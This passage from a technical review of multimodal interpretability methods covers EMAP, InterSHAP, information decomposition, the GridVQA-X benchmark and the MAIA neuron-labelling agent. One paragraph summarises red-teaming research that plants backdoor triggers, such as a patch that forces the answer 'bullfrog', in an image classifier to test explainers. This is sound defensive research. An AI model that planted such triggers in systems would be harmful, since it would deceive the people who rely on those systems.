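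*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) turns this remainder into an explanation. It splits a model into its additive part and its interactions, then applies LIME to each separately. LIME perturbs pieces of the input and fits a linear model to the changes in output. In one example, LXMERT answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. The additive part highlights a bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which are glass. The interaction part highlights only the table, which suggests that the question directed the model to it. MultiViz, a later visualisation tool, uses second-order gradients to look for such interactions.

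### Partial information decomposition

EMAP describes a trained model, whereas partial information decomposition, the division into redundancy, unique information and synergy that Liang and colleagues use, can describe a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. It starts from mutual information: $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. As *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out, the redundancy $R$, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ and the synergy $S$ must satisfy

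$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$

$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = R + U_2.$$

For XOR with fair, independent bits, these equations are enough to determine all four terms. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero, and the one bit of information that the inputs give together is synergy.

For AND they are not enough. The two inputs together give 0.81 bits and each alone gives 0.31. That fits a redundancy of 0.31 with a synergy of 0.50, but it also fits no redundancy, 0.31 bits of unique information in each input and a synergy of 0.19. Liang and colleagues adopt a definition that settles the choice. They consider every distribution $q$ that preserves each modality's own relationship to the label but may pair the modalities differently, and define

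$$S = I_p(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_{q} I_q(X_1, X_2; Y),$$

where $p$ is the real distribution. Synergy is the information that depends on how the modalities occur together.

In the AND data, the three input pairs with label 0 are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), each with probability 1/4. Suppose we re-pair the bits so that these cases become (0,0) with probability 1/2 and (1,1) with probability 1/4. Each bit is still 0 or 1 as often as before for each label, but the two bits are now always equal, so the second adds no information. The information that the two bits together provide about the label falls from 0.81 to 0.31 bits, and it can't fall further because either bit alone still provides that much. Synergy is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits, redundancy is 0.31 bits and there is no unique information. There is redundancy even though the original inputs are independent, because a 0 in either input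 is enough to show that the label is 0.

Liang and colleagues propose two estimators. CVX solves the minimisation exactly for data with few distinct values, so images and texts must first be clustered. BATCH approximates it with neural networks. Both recover the exact values for AND, OR and XOR.

In their harder test, one hidden vector goes only into the first modality, one only into the second and one into both, and the designer chooses which vectors determine the label. When the two single-modality vectors determine it together, Liang and colleagues list the truth as 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else. CVX estimates 0.14 bits of synergy and BATCH 0.15, about a quarter of the true amount. Their redundancy estimates are 0.07 and 0.11 bits, respectively, although the true value is zero.

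These results may be better than they look, because the listed truth is open to question. Liang and colleagues calculated its size in bits from the test accuracy of the best model they trained, about 74% for this dataset, using a formula that gives the most information compatible with that accuracy. Fano's inequality, a standard lower bound, allows as little as 0.17 bits, so the estimators' totals of 0.22 and 0.30 bits could be right.

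The label may not be purely synergistic either. It comes from thresholding an average over both vectors, so one vector alone could carry information about it, as one input bit does for AND. A model that Liang and colleagues class as additive reached 66% on this dataset, whereas an additive model can't beat chance on XOR. The reported redundancy may therefore be partly real. A rule that uses both inputs doesn't guarantee pure synergy, so designers should check how well each modality alone predicts the label.

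The estimators disagree on real question sets. CVX attributes 75% of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83% in CLEVR to synergy, while the BATCH figures work out to about a third for VQA 2.0 and half for CLEVR. The CVX totals are also above 6, although Liang and colleagues say they kept only yes/no questions, whose answers can carry at most one bit. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, though both estimators find synergy to be the largest component, which is plausible for balanced question sets.

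### InterSHAP

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which expresses interactions as a percentage of a model's behaviour. Let $v$ be the model's output when it receives only some of the modalities. The basic quantity is the pairwise difference

$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

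It is zero if the modalities' effects simply add up. With more than two modalities, the difference between modalities $i$ and $j$ can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over every set $S$ of the other modalities:

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2(M-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(S),$$

where $M$ is the number of modalities and $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the pairwise difference with the modalities in $S$ already present. With two modalities, the only such set is empty and the weight is one half. InterSHAP counts both $\phi_{12}$ and $\phi_{21}$, which restores the full difference, and comes to

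$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{|\Delta|}{|\Delta| + |v(\text{first}) - v(\text{neither})| + |v(\text{second}) - v(\text{neither})|}.$$

For a score over a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each difference over the examples before taking its absolute value.

A model can't usually run with a modality missing, so Wenderoth and colleagues substitute that modality from other examples and average the results. With this substitution, $\Delta$ is the same quantity as EMAP's remainder $f - \hat f$, as long as both use the same output and the same examples. EMAP removes this quantity and measures accuracy, while InterSHAP measures its size. For the output, Wenderoth and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class. If a model computes AND and both bits are 1, the output is 1 with both modalities present, 0.5 with either one substituted, and 0.25 with both substituted, so $\Delta$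 is 0.25. Each modality also contributes 0.25 on its own, which makes InterSHAP 33%. Averaging over all four inputs gives the same percentage.

| | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after EMAP | 50% (chance) | 100% |
| Synergy, out of the total information | 1 of 1 bit | 0.50 of 0.81 bits |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 33% |

To test the score, Wenderoth and colleagues generated four datasets of 20,000 examples from two random bits, each turned into a noisy vector. The label is the XOR of the bits in three of the datasets and random in the fourth. In the synergy dataset, each modality holds one bit. In the uniqueness dataset, one modality holds both bits and the other holds noise, so computing the label requires two features from the same modality. In the redundancy dataset, both modalities hold both bits. They scored a hand-written XOR function, whose behaviour they know exactly, and small networks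 trained on each dataset. The last row gives the networks' F1 score, an accuracy measure for which chance is about 50 here.

| | Uniqueness | Synergy | Redundancy | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP, XOR function | 0.0% | 99.7% | – | – |
| InterSHAP, trained network | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| F1 lost under EMAP, trained network | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| F1, trained network | 99.5 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 50.0 |

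InterSHAP passes the tests where the correct score is known, but those scores are only 0% and 100%, so the tests don't establish what a score of 40% should mean. Wenderoth and colleagues say they could not predict the scores for redundancy and random labels, since a network can use redundant inputs in many ways.

Redundancy can also raise the score. Suppose a model can identify the ball's colour as red from either the picture or a caption that mentions it, but not without them. Then $v$ is 1 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so $\Delta$ is −1 and InterSHAP is 33%, the same as for AND. InterSHAP discards the minus sign, which would distinguish the two cases. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the pairwise difference to individual image patches and words, keeps the sign, and interprets a negative value as conflict or redundancy.

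A second set of synthetic data tests intermediate cases. Wenderoth and colleagues generated it with a method from Liang and colleagues, in which the label depends on whether a sum exceeds a threshold. InterSHAP was 2–3% when one modality determined the label, 7–10% for mixtures and 15% for the "synergy" version. This order is correct, and the low maximum also makes sense, because one modality alone already gave an average F1 of 79, compared with 87.6 for both. This supports the suspicion that a threshold on a sum doesn't produce pure synergy.

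The test becomes harder to interpret with more modalities. On the synergy data, the InterSHAP score fell from 98% with two modalities to 89% with three and 64% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues point out that the data contain less synergy, because their rule labels an example positive only if exactly one bit is 1, so any two 1s are enough to make the label negative. The networks also learned the rule less well. They concede that a fault in InterSHAP could have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

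Whether a model counts as having an interaction also depends on which output one measures. EMAP works on logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. A model whose logit is $-6 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$ is additive in its logits, so their pairwise difference is zero. Its probabilities are about 0.00, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.88, a soft version of AND, and their pairwise difference is 0.64. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) uses the log of the predicted risk because exponentiating it would introduce interactions that the network had not learned. It also uses a different formula for the size of the interaction. In its worked example, the outputs are 1.05 with both modalities, 0.4 and 0.6 with one, and 0 with neither. It reports an interaction of 2.4%, whereas the original formula gives 4.8%. Percentages from different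 studies are comparable only if the studies use the same type of output and the same formula.

### What the data require and what a model learned

A model may not learn the synergy that a dataset requires. On the two-modality synergy (XOR) data, Wenderoth and colleagues compared networks that join the modalities at the input, before the hidden layer or just before the output. Their InterSHAP scores were 98.0%, 94.8% and 0.5%, and their F1 scores were 92.4, 80.0 and 49.7. An explainer that reported no interaction in the last network would be right about the model, even though the labels depend entirely on an interaction. That network also scored an F1 of only 60.5 on the uniqueness data, where one modality suffices, so it was poorly trained in general, and its failure on XOR was not only due to difficulty combining modalities.

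InterSHAP attributes 57.8% of the behaviour of the network trained on random labels to interactions, even though there was no real pattern to learn. The network had probably memorised training examples by combining features from both modalities. EMAP shows almost no loss in accuracy, because the network was already at chance.

A network's success on the synergy data is therefore much more informative than its failure. Networks trained on either modality alone scored about 50, so a network that scores 92.4 must have combined the two, and an explainer that finds no interaction in it is wrong. We still can't tell from the score which features the network combined or how.

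Some model designs also learn synergy less readily than others. Liang and colleagues measured the interactions in the predictions of ten types of model by replacing the labels with those predictions. On datasets specialised for each kind of information, the models captured on average 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 bits of unique information and only 0.21 bits of synergy.

In real data, the more common worry is that models can answer from the text alone. Hessel and Lee recall that a method that ignored the image beat an early visual question answering challenge, and VQA 2.0 was a response to such findings. The problem has persisted in newer formats. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 58–64% of the questions in three video benchmarks without the video, and GPT-5 answered 57.1% in one of them. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models on questions from a range of datasets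 without the images, and removed the questions they could still answer.

Careful construction can prevent this shortcut. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a question set about long first-person recordings, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A stronger model might still find cues that this one missed. Designers also need an image-only test because, by the equations above, all the information in a dataset is synergy only if each modality alone carries none.

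*MM-SHAP* (2022) estimates how much of a model's output comes from each modality, whether or not its answers are correct. It attributed an average of 62.4% of the output to the text for a version of the vision-language model ALBEF trained for question answering. These shares do not measure interaction, because a model that computes XOR and one that adds two equally important inputs would both show an even split between the modalities.

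InterSHAP scores on real data have mostly been low. Wenderoth and colleagues obtained 0.4–1.9% for networks that classify cells from RNA and protein measurements, and 1.2–12.3% for models of intensive-care patients. Scores remain modest even with training methods designed to encourage synergy. *InfMasking* (2026) raised InterSHAP from 0.25% to 8.91% on one benchmark and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another, and *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) raised it from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset. Liang and colleagues' BATCH estimator had attributed about half of the information in UR-FUNNY to synergy. This might mean that models leave much of the available synergy unused, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because BATCH measures a share of information and InterSHAP measures a share of changes in output.

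A low average can also hide interactions that matter. In the cell data, Wenderoth and colleagues found that predictions for two rare cell types, which make up 6.5% of the cells, depended largely on interactions between RNA and protein, yet EMAP showed no loss of performance. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those cells, but they measured performance with a version of F1 that weights every cell type equally. A better explanation may be that, as with AND, the interactions changed the network's scores without changing which cell type had the highest score.

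## GridVQA-X: paired models trained to answer in different ways

A model that succeeds on data with known synergy must have combined the modalities, but its success doesn't show how. Counting the red squares in a picture requires matching the words "red squares" to the picture, while counting the red squares left of a blue circle also requires comparing positions. For *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture, one on data that require spatial relations and one on data in which matching colours and shapes is enough. A faithful explainer should produce different explanations for the two models. Belsare and colleagues conclude that widely used explainers don't, although much of their evidence compares the models on different pictures.

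### Scenes, questions and masks

Each picture is a square grid, sparsely or densely filled with coloured geometric shapes. A question names a target, which the model must find or count, and usually one or more anchors, which specify where to look. In "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", the red squares are the target and the blue circle is the anchor. The questions follow five templates.

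| Template | Example | Levels of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute only | Is there any red circle? | 1 |
| Shape only | Is there any circle left of the pentagon? | 1–2 |
| Colour only | Is there any red object left of the blue object? | 1–2 |
| Mixed | Is there any red circle left of the blue pentagon? | 1–3 |
| Comparison | Are there more red circles than blue pentagons? | 1–3 |

For the spatial templates, depth is the number of anchors. All templates except comparison have a counting form ("how many") and an existence form ("is there any"). With two densities, this makes 38 settings.

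The ground-truth mask covers the targets and the anchors. To show that this explanation is unique, Belsare and colleagues argue that changing any other object $o_d$ leaves the answer $y$ as it was:

$$P(y \mid do(o_d \to o_d')) = P(y),$$

where $do$ means that an experimenter makes the change. The project's dataset card, *GridVQA-X Datasets*, accordingly gives all other objects a causal effect of exactly zero.

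That is too strong, because the correct count goes up by one if a green square left of the circle turns red, or if a red square on the right moves to the left. The equation holds only for changes that don't create a new target, such as removing an object. In existence questions, if two red squares are left of the circle, removing either one leaves the answer at "yes", so single removals miss both. If the answer is "no", there is no target and the mask contains only the anchors, even though a model can only establish the "no" by checking other parts of the grid.

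### Two sets of training data

For both sets, the generator places the anchors, works out where the relation holds and puts the targets there. The sets differ in the remaining objects. In the shortcut data, which Belsare and colleagues call D_spur, nothing outside the permitted region matches the target. The number of red squares left of the blue circle always equals the number in the whole picture, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring the words "left of the blue circle". In the relational data, D_pure, the generator adds red squares outside the region, so counting every red square gives too high an answer.

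A question with several anchors allows a subtler shortcut, which is to ignore one of them. Let $V_i$ be the region that anchor $i$ permits. For each anchor $k$, the generator of the relational data finds the cells that satisfy every relation except the one to $k$:

$$C_k = \Big(\bigcap_{i \neq k} V_i\Big) \setminus V_k.$$

Suppose the question is how many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle, and $k$ is the triangle. Then $C_k$ contains the cells left of the circle but not above the triangle. The generator puts a red square in one of these cells, so a model that ignores the triangle counts too many squares.

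Belsare and colleagues then measured how often the shortcuts give the right answer. Counting everything that matches the target is correct for 100% of the shortcut data and 36% of the relational data. Ignoring one of two anchors is correct for only 16–17% of mixed counting questions in dense grids. Always giving the most common answer is correct for up to 37% of the three-anchor counting questions in sparse grids, so it can't explain high accuracy.

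### What the two models learned

Both models use MDETR, a transformer that detects the objects a text refers to. Each model first learns to locate the objects named in the question, with the correct boxes as a guide, and in a second phase learns to answer. The relational model, M_pure, is trained on the relational data, and the shortcut model, M_spur, is trained on the shortcut data.

On the relational data, the relational model scored 100% in 37 of 38 settings and 98% in the other. Four open-weight VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-30B, answered only 20–32% of the sparse counting questions of the red-square type correctly, so none could have replaced the relational model.

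The shortcut model scored 100% on its own data but 49% on the relational data, where its errors followed the expected pattern. It answered every attribute-only question correctly. On counting questions with a spatial relation, it scored 8–36% in sparse grids and 0–6% in dense ones. On existence questions with a relation, it scored 46–62%, about what we'd expect from a model that answers "yes" whenever the picture contains a matching object.

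These results are good evidence that the two models follow different rules, but they don't quite show that the shortcut model always counts every match. If it did, and each relational picture contained an extra matching object as intended, it would get every spatial counting question wrong. It scored 36% in one sparse setting, so either some pictures lack the extra object or the model sometimes does something else. Belsare and colleagues also don't report how the relational model performs on the shortcut data, where its rule should work equally well.

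### One question, two routes

Suppose a grid has red squares in columns 1 and 3, a blue circle in column 5 and a green triangle in column 6. The question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The relational model finds the circle and counts the red squares to its left. The shortcut model counts the red squares in the whole grid. Both answer two. If each model follows its rule perfectly, changes to the picture or the question reveal the difference.

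| Change | Relational model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the red square in column 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the blue circle to column 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add a red square in column 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Add that square and ask about "right of" | 1 | 3 |

For the original picture, a faithful explainer should give importance to the red squares for both models, but to the blue circle and the word "left" only for the relational model. Once column 7 contains a red square, that square should also matter to the shortcut model.

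### The explainers and their scores

Belsare and colleagues tested three local explainers (DIME, MultiSHAP and the gradient method from MultiViz), which produce a map for each answer. They also tested two global ones, EMAP and InterSHAP, which reduce a model's behaviour to one interaction score. Their paper lists partial information decomposition as a third global method but gives no scores for it.

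They scored the local maps by mass accuracy and IoU. The table shows the results for counting questions like the one above, with mixed attributes and one anchor in a sparse grid. The figures after ± are the reported spread, presumably the standard deviation across questions.

| Explainer | Mass, relational model | Mass, shortcut model | IoU, relational model | IoU, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
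| DIME | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.60 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.18 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.18 |
| MultiViz | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.04 |

Averaged over all 38 settings, mass accuracy for the relational and shortcut models is 0.28 and 0.27 with DIME, 0.56 and 0.64 with MultiSHAP, and 0.44 and 0.42 with MultiViz. Belsare and colleagues report 0.616 and 0.689 for MultiSHAP, which are close to the averages for sparse grids alone.

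GridVQA-X reports the global scores without any measure of spread. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to cross-modal interaction. For the relational model on mixed counting questions, EMAP's interaction share fell from 0.82 with one anchor to 0.67 with three, and the InterSHAP score fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

### What "fail to distinguish" means

No one in this study tried to identify the models from their explanations. The claim that the local explainers fail to distinguish the models is based largely on mass accuracy. MultiViz scored about the same for both models, and MultiSHAP scored higher for the shortcut model. DIME's maps were so diffuse that they overlapped the true targets even when the shortcut model had not used the relation, a result Belsare and colleagues call "accidental faithfulness".

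However, a perfect explainer would produce equal mass accuracy here. The tables report each model's score on its own kind of data, and in the shortcut data every red square is inside the mask. Suppose all objects are the same size and a perfect map spreads its relevance evenly over the objects a model uses. The scores for the example are then as follows.

| Picture | Mass, relational model | Mass, shortcut model | IoU, relational model | IoU, shortcut model |
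|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Red square added in column 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the original picture, the perfect map for the shortcut model leaves out the circle, but all its relevance is inside the mask, so the omission affects only IoU. Mass accuracy separates the models once the picture contains a red square that only the shortcut model counts, and that comparison requires giving both models the same relational pictures. Belsare and colleagues ran the explainers on the shortcut model with these pictures, but they report the results only in charts, without a table for each setting.

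The difference in pictures could also explain why MultiSHAP scored higher for the shortcut model. Belsare and colleagues suggest that methods based on Shapley values suit simple feature matching better than spatial reasoning. But they also observe that MultiSHAP highlights every object that matches the target, including those on the wrong side of the anchor. The relational data contain many such objects and the shortcut data contain none. An explainer that ignored the model and highlighted everything the question mentions would have a mass accuracy of 1.00 in the original picture and 0.75 after the red square is added.

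Attribute-only questions give another reason for doubt. They involve no relation, so both models should just count the matching objects. But MultiSHAP's mass accuracy on the counting version still differed between the models. In sparse grids it was 0.67 for the relational model and 0.75 for the shortcut model, and in dense grids it was 0.69 and 0.85. Gaps of this size can therefore arise without any difference in spatial reasoning.

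The case against the global explainers is weaker still. Belsare and colleagues say that EMAP "hallucinates synergy" in the shortcut model, but counting the objects named in a question is a real cross-modal interaction. Suppose picture A has one red square and three blue circles, and picture B has three red squares and one blue circle. Switching from A to B raises the count if the question names red squares and lowers it if the question names blue circles, so the effect of the picture depends on the question.

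| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| "How many red squares?" | 1 | 3 |
| "How many blue circles?" | 3 | 1 |

Every row and column averages 2, so EMAP's additive projection is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 in all four cases and can't be used to answer any of the questions. As with XOR, the answer depends entirely on the combination of image and text, even though it involves no spatial relation. A high interaction score is therefore correct for the shortcut model.

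Belsare and colleagues also require interaction scores to rise with the number of anchors in the relational model. The definitions of EMAP and InterSHAP don't imply such a rise, because neither method measures the number of reasoning steps. Adding anchors shrinks the permitted region and may make the answers easier to guess, which could lower the share due to interaction. The scores fall as anchors are added, which does show that neither method works as a measure of spatial complexity.

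### Whether training fixes the explanation

Belsare and colleagues describe their explanations as mathematically guaranteed. The guarantee applies mainly to the data, because it concerns the generator and the correct answers. Training and accuracy tests narrow down the ways a model could be working, but they don't establish which one it uses.

For example, a model could count the red squares left of the circle directly, or it could count all the red squares and subtract those that are not to the left. The two methods always give the same answer, so no accuracy test can distinguish them, but only the second counts the square in column 7. Removing that square changes neither model's answer. Whether a heatmap should mark it therefore depends on whether the map is meant to show what would change the answer or what the model used to compute it. Belsare and colleagues would count any relevance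 on that square as unfaithful to the relational model.

The first phase of training teaches both models to locate objects named in the question, so the shortcut model may still detect the blue circle internally even if the circle has no effect on its answer.

Direct tests could close much of this gap for claims about inputs. Experimenters could move the circle or swap "left" and "right" in each test question, and keep only the cases where the model reacts as its supposed rule predicts. The published checks instead rely on accuracy across whole groups of questions. To test claims about internal parts, experimenters would still need parts set by design, as with synthetic neurons.

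### What a heatmap can express

A heatmap cannot represent the relation "left of". A third model might misread "left of" as "within four columns of" and still answer "two" for the original picture, using the same squares and circle as the relational model. Faithful heatmaps for these two models could look identical. Both would correctly show which inputs mattered, but not which relation each model applied to them.

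This defence is less convincing for the pair that Belsare and colleagues trained, because those models depend on different objects. A heatmap can show that the circle matters to only one model, or that the red square in column 7 matters only to the shortcut model. If an explainer produced the same map for both models on such a picture, at least one map would be wrong about which inputs its model depends on. Scores for words could reveal more, since the word "left" should matter only to the relational model. Belsare and colleagues planned to examine how much directional words matter, but their tables give scores only for regions of the image.

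Another, more practical reply to the defence is that people read heatmaps as evidence of reasoning. Someone who sees the red squares and the blue circle highlighted will probably conclude that the model compared their positions. If it did not, the viewer has been misled, even if the map correctly shows which inputs the model used.

A user study gives this reply some indirect support. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. For classifiers that relied on a planted artefact, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made participants more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty models, even when the researchers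 had warned them about possible artefacts. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user, gave a median rating of 2.

Participants weren't asked what they thought the heatmaps showed, and the study involved neither language nor spatial relations. It still suggests that a benchmark should test separately whether a map identifies the right inputs and whether people draw the right conclusions from it. Belsare and colleagues tested only the first but describe the result as an "illusion of interpretability", which is partly a claim about the second.

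### Earlier tests with planted features

Researchers had already used paired models and planted shortcuts to test explainers of image classifiers. GridVQA-X extends the idea to a shortcut that involves both the question and the picture.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms. They used the same pictures to train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance, but did not reduce the scene classifier's accuracy. A good explainer should therefore give the object much more importance in the object classifier. TCAV and Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, while Guided Backprop's maps changed little. Grad-CAM did far better here than on CLEVR-XAI, probably because its coarse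 maps are precise enough for objects scaled to at least a third of the scene. Since both classifiers saw the same pictures, the comparison avoids the main weakness of the GridVQA-X tables.

Adebayo and colleagues checked more directly whether their models relied on an artefact, such as a hospital tag on a hand X-ray. They added the artefact to pictures without one and recorded how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. A "spurious" model had to switch more than 85% of the time and a "normal" model less than 10%. They then compared heatmaps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Four explainers scored 0.65–0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, but also 0.46–0.61 for the model that did not. The explainers had therefore responded partly to the tag itself, whether or not the model used it.

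Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps of untagged pictures gave little sign that a model relied on tags, so a user who doesn't know what to look for could easily miss the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, however, argues that some explainers may detect unknown shortcuts.

Another approach is to plant a trojan, a trigger that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face patch on any picture led the model to answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. They gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating it.

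Casper and colleagues also tested tools that generate images from the model alone, without any examples of the trigger. People then tried to identify the trigger from these images. They chose correctly from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this work. The competition paper calls such tests a basic sanity check. Models tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so a tool that finds trojans may still miss the weaker shortcuts that models learn in ordinary training.

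## Artificial neurons and planted circuits: testing descriptions of a model's internals

Researchers have built artificial neurons that respond to a chosen concept and small transformers that contain a chosen circuit. They built these to test claims about a model's internal parts, which GridVQA-X can't test. The artificial neurons take either images or text, and the transformers take only text.

### Neurons assembled from detection models

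A neuron in a vision network produces an activation, a number that is high for some images and low for others. Researchers usually label a neuron by what its high-scoring images have in common. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built on the vision-language model GPT-4V to automate this work. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a neuron. A program can find the 15 images in a large collection that activate the neuron most, generate new images from text, or edit an image and measure the activation again. After several rounds, MAIA returns a description and a short label.

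To check these labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues needed neurons with a known trigger, so they built artificial ones from two existing models. Grounded DINO searches an image for whatever a text prompt names and draws boxes around it. SAM then traces the outline of the object in each box. With the prompt "ball", the artificial neuron returns a copy of the image in which only the ball is visible, and its activation is Grounded DINO's confidence in the match. MAIA can experiment on it as it would on a real neuron. The concepts used as prompts come from a collection of 60,000 human-written descriptions of real neurons.

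| Kind of neuron | Example | Activation | Entries in the paper's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | Stripes | Confidence that stripes are present | 45 |
| Either of two concepts | Dog or instrument | Confidence in the one present, or the average if both are | 24 |
| A concept in a given context | Ball, if there is also a hand | Confidence in the ball, provided a hand is present | 19 |

The paper gives the total as 85, although its list has 88 entries.

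Neurons that respond to an object only in a certain context show why experiments are useful. The images that most activate the ball-and-hand neuron all contain a ball and a hand, but the neuron highlights only the ball. A method that only captions those images could easily answer "ball". To find that the hand is also required, an agent has to replace it and see the activation disappear. MAIA's image editor sometimes fails at such edits, for example by leaving in an object it was supposed to remove.

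Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that their detectors can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle tyres. The artificial neurons in the set therefore all respond to things that are easy to name.

The ground truth is also slightly uncertain, because the label is the text prompt, while the neuron's behaviour depends on how Grounded DINO responds to that prompt. If the detector also responded to oranges when given the prompt "balls", then "balls and oranges" would describe the neuron more accurately, but "balls" would match the label better. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the two models can consistently segment every concept. This check makes missed balls unlikely, but it does less to rule out false detections.

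### How people scored the descriptions

Human judges saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the label better. For the label "tail", they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The comparison included MILAN, an earlier model that captions the images that most activate a neuron without running experiments, and human experts, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons.

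Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%. Rott Shaham and colleagues interpret the 53% as a slight preference for MAIA, but it is better described as a tie. They report a 95% margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points, which can't be right. With a quarter of the 85 neurons, about 21, and ten judges for each, the margin would be about 7 points even if every judgement were independent.

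We also can't convert these percentages into an error rate for MAIA's labels, because one description wins each comparison even when both are wrong. The result does support the claim that running experiments produces better descriptions than captioning, at least for concepts with a simple name.

### The same agent on real neurons

Real neurons have no correct label to compare against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a label predicts the neuron's activation on new images. Each neuron had three labels, one each from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. GPT-4 used each label to write seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images, which made a pool of 42 prompts. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers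 measured the neuron's activation on them.

Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but is labeled only "trains", a prompt about dogs may be among the neutral ones and produce a high activation. This works only if another method has identified the response to dogs, since otherwise the pool may contain no prompts about them.

The test covered 100 neurons in each of three vision models, including the image encoder of one version of CLIP. For the CLIP neurons, the table gives the average activation on matching images minus the average on neutral images, calculated from the paper's figures. CLIP-Dissect is an older automatic labelling method.

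| CLIP layers | Neurons | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts (a quarter of the neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (earliest) | 10 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| Block 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Block 4 (latest) | 40 | 2.26 | 3.39 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| All | 100 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues emphasise only the average activation on images that match the label, where MAIA narrowly leads CLIP-Dissect by 3.41 to 3.36. A good label should also identify images that leave the neuron inactive. CLIP-Dissect has the larger difference in average activation between the two sets of images, both overall and in every block except the last. The averages use raw activations, so a few neurons with large values can dominate them.

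In the earliest block, MAIA's labels barely separate the two sets of images, and the experts' labels do worse. Early layers in vision networks tend to detect edges and simple textures, which the artificial neurons can't imitate. A good result on artificial neurons is therefore relevant mainly to the later layers. It also concerns only what activates a neuron, not how CLIP uses the neuron when it compares an image with a text.

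Results also depend on the agent's tools. On the CLIP neurons that the experts labelled, activation on matching images was 2.34 when MAIA could use only existing images, 3.62 with images from Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with images from DALL-E 3. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that better tools would improve MAIA. DALL-E 3 also produced the test images, which may explain part of its gain over Stable Diffusion.

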